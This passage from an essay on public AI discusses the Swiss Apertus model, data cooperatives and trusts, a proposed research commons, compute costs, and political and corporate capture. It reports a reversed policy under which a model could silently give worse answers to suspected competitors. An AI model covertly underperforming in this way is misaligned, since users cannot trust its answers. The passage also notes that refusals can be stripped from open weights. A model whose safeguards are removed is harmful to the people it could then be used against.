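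Cooperatives of ordinary internet users would have much less leverage. If a million people each contributed 100,000 tokens of writing, about the length of a novel, they would have 100 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of what Apertus trained on, and a developer could easily do without it. A group can bargain only if it has something hard to replace. For example, Lia Rumantscha, which promotes Romansh, attributes the improvement in Apertus's translations to training material and research from its work with the University of Zurich. A group of hospitals with records of a rare disease would be in a similar position.

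A trust's independence also depends on who sets it up. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to govern data from a district it wanted to build in Toronto. Critics objected that the company was designing its own overseer. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in 2019 and the project in 2020.

### A research commons with the resources to compete

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls for a shared institution that would let independent researchers work at the frontier. He takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks seriously but thinks the fear of misuse has made people too willing to let a few companies decide who may do research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using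 it to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

The commons would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them large amounts of compute, access to the best models and staff to run everything. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. Konwinski wrote the essay the day after a meeting called Open Frontier, where academic and industry researchers resolved to create such an institution.

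He compares the choice to the early internet, when engineers kept the basic protocols open and nobody needed a telephone company's permission to start a website. The comparison supports open standards better than it supports a research commons. A protocol costs almost nothing to copy and users pay for their own equipment, but a frontier laboratory needs new chips and electricity every year, and somebody has to decide which experiments get them. The essay doesn't say who would make that decision, or who would decide whether to publish a dangerous result.

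Konwinski accepts that the commons would never match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that having less money would push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. That is plausible, because one good idea can matter more than a large cluster, but the companies could adopt any published idea and run it on more chips. The commons would be more distinctive in research that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent tests of the companies' models. Testers would need access that the companies couldn't withdraw, but under his plan the companies would be among the commons' contributors.

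### Cost, capture and delay

Even a 90-day training run on the whole Alps supercomputer, at the efficiency of Apertus's first run, would provide only about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4. Catching up with the frontier would take a much bigger machine, and keeping up would take an even bigger one a year or two later. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. A group of rich countries could afford that. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has long spent more than a billion Swiss francs a year. But CERN's members agree on what they want from a particle accelerator, whereas governments that see AI as a source of military and economic advantage may not want to share it.

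A cheaper way to get a good public model is to start from somebody else's. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts several open models, including Apertus, to the languages of South-East Asia. A government that post-trained the best Chinese model would have a model close to the frontier for a small fraction of the price. But it couldn't check what data the original was trained on, and it would depend on the Chinese company to keep publishing new models.

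Speed is also a difficulty for public AI. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2024) complains that position papers on public AI often describe the industry as it was six months earlier, which he calls "an eternity in the AI industry". Apertus shows that a public team with its own computer can keep to a regular schedule, with a major update after ten months and another due within a year. A programme that had to ask a parliament for each new machine would be slower.

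In one form of political capture, a government that funds a model could press its developers to make it favour the ruling party. The risk would grow if public offices and schools all relied on the model. Apertus has some good protections against this. Universities run it, the charter that guides its behaviour is public, and the team publishes intermediate versions, so outsiders could trace a suspicious change. Because the weights are published, anyone who dislikes a new version can keep using the old one. Users of a public chatbot without published weights would not have that option, and would depend on the state as they now depend on a company.

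Companies can capture public AI too. Nathan Sanders and Schneier warn that technology companies use the phrase "sovereign AI" to sell equipment to governments, which pay for infrastructure they may not control. Switzerland controls Apertus but can't make the chips it needs. Schlag argues that the country needs its own model because access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed, but access to foreign chips isn't guaranteed either. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on chip exports that would have applied to Switzerland, though it abandoned them in May before they took effect. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using its existing model and computer for years, but it would struggle to train a competitive successor.

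Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, since anyone can strip out the model's refusals, so they tested versions without refusals before release. A public model good enough to compete with the best private ones would lose this defence. Its builders would have to choose between publishing a dangerous model and keeping the weights on public servers, where officials would decide who could use them.
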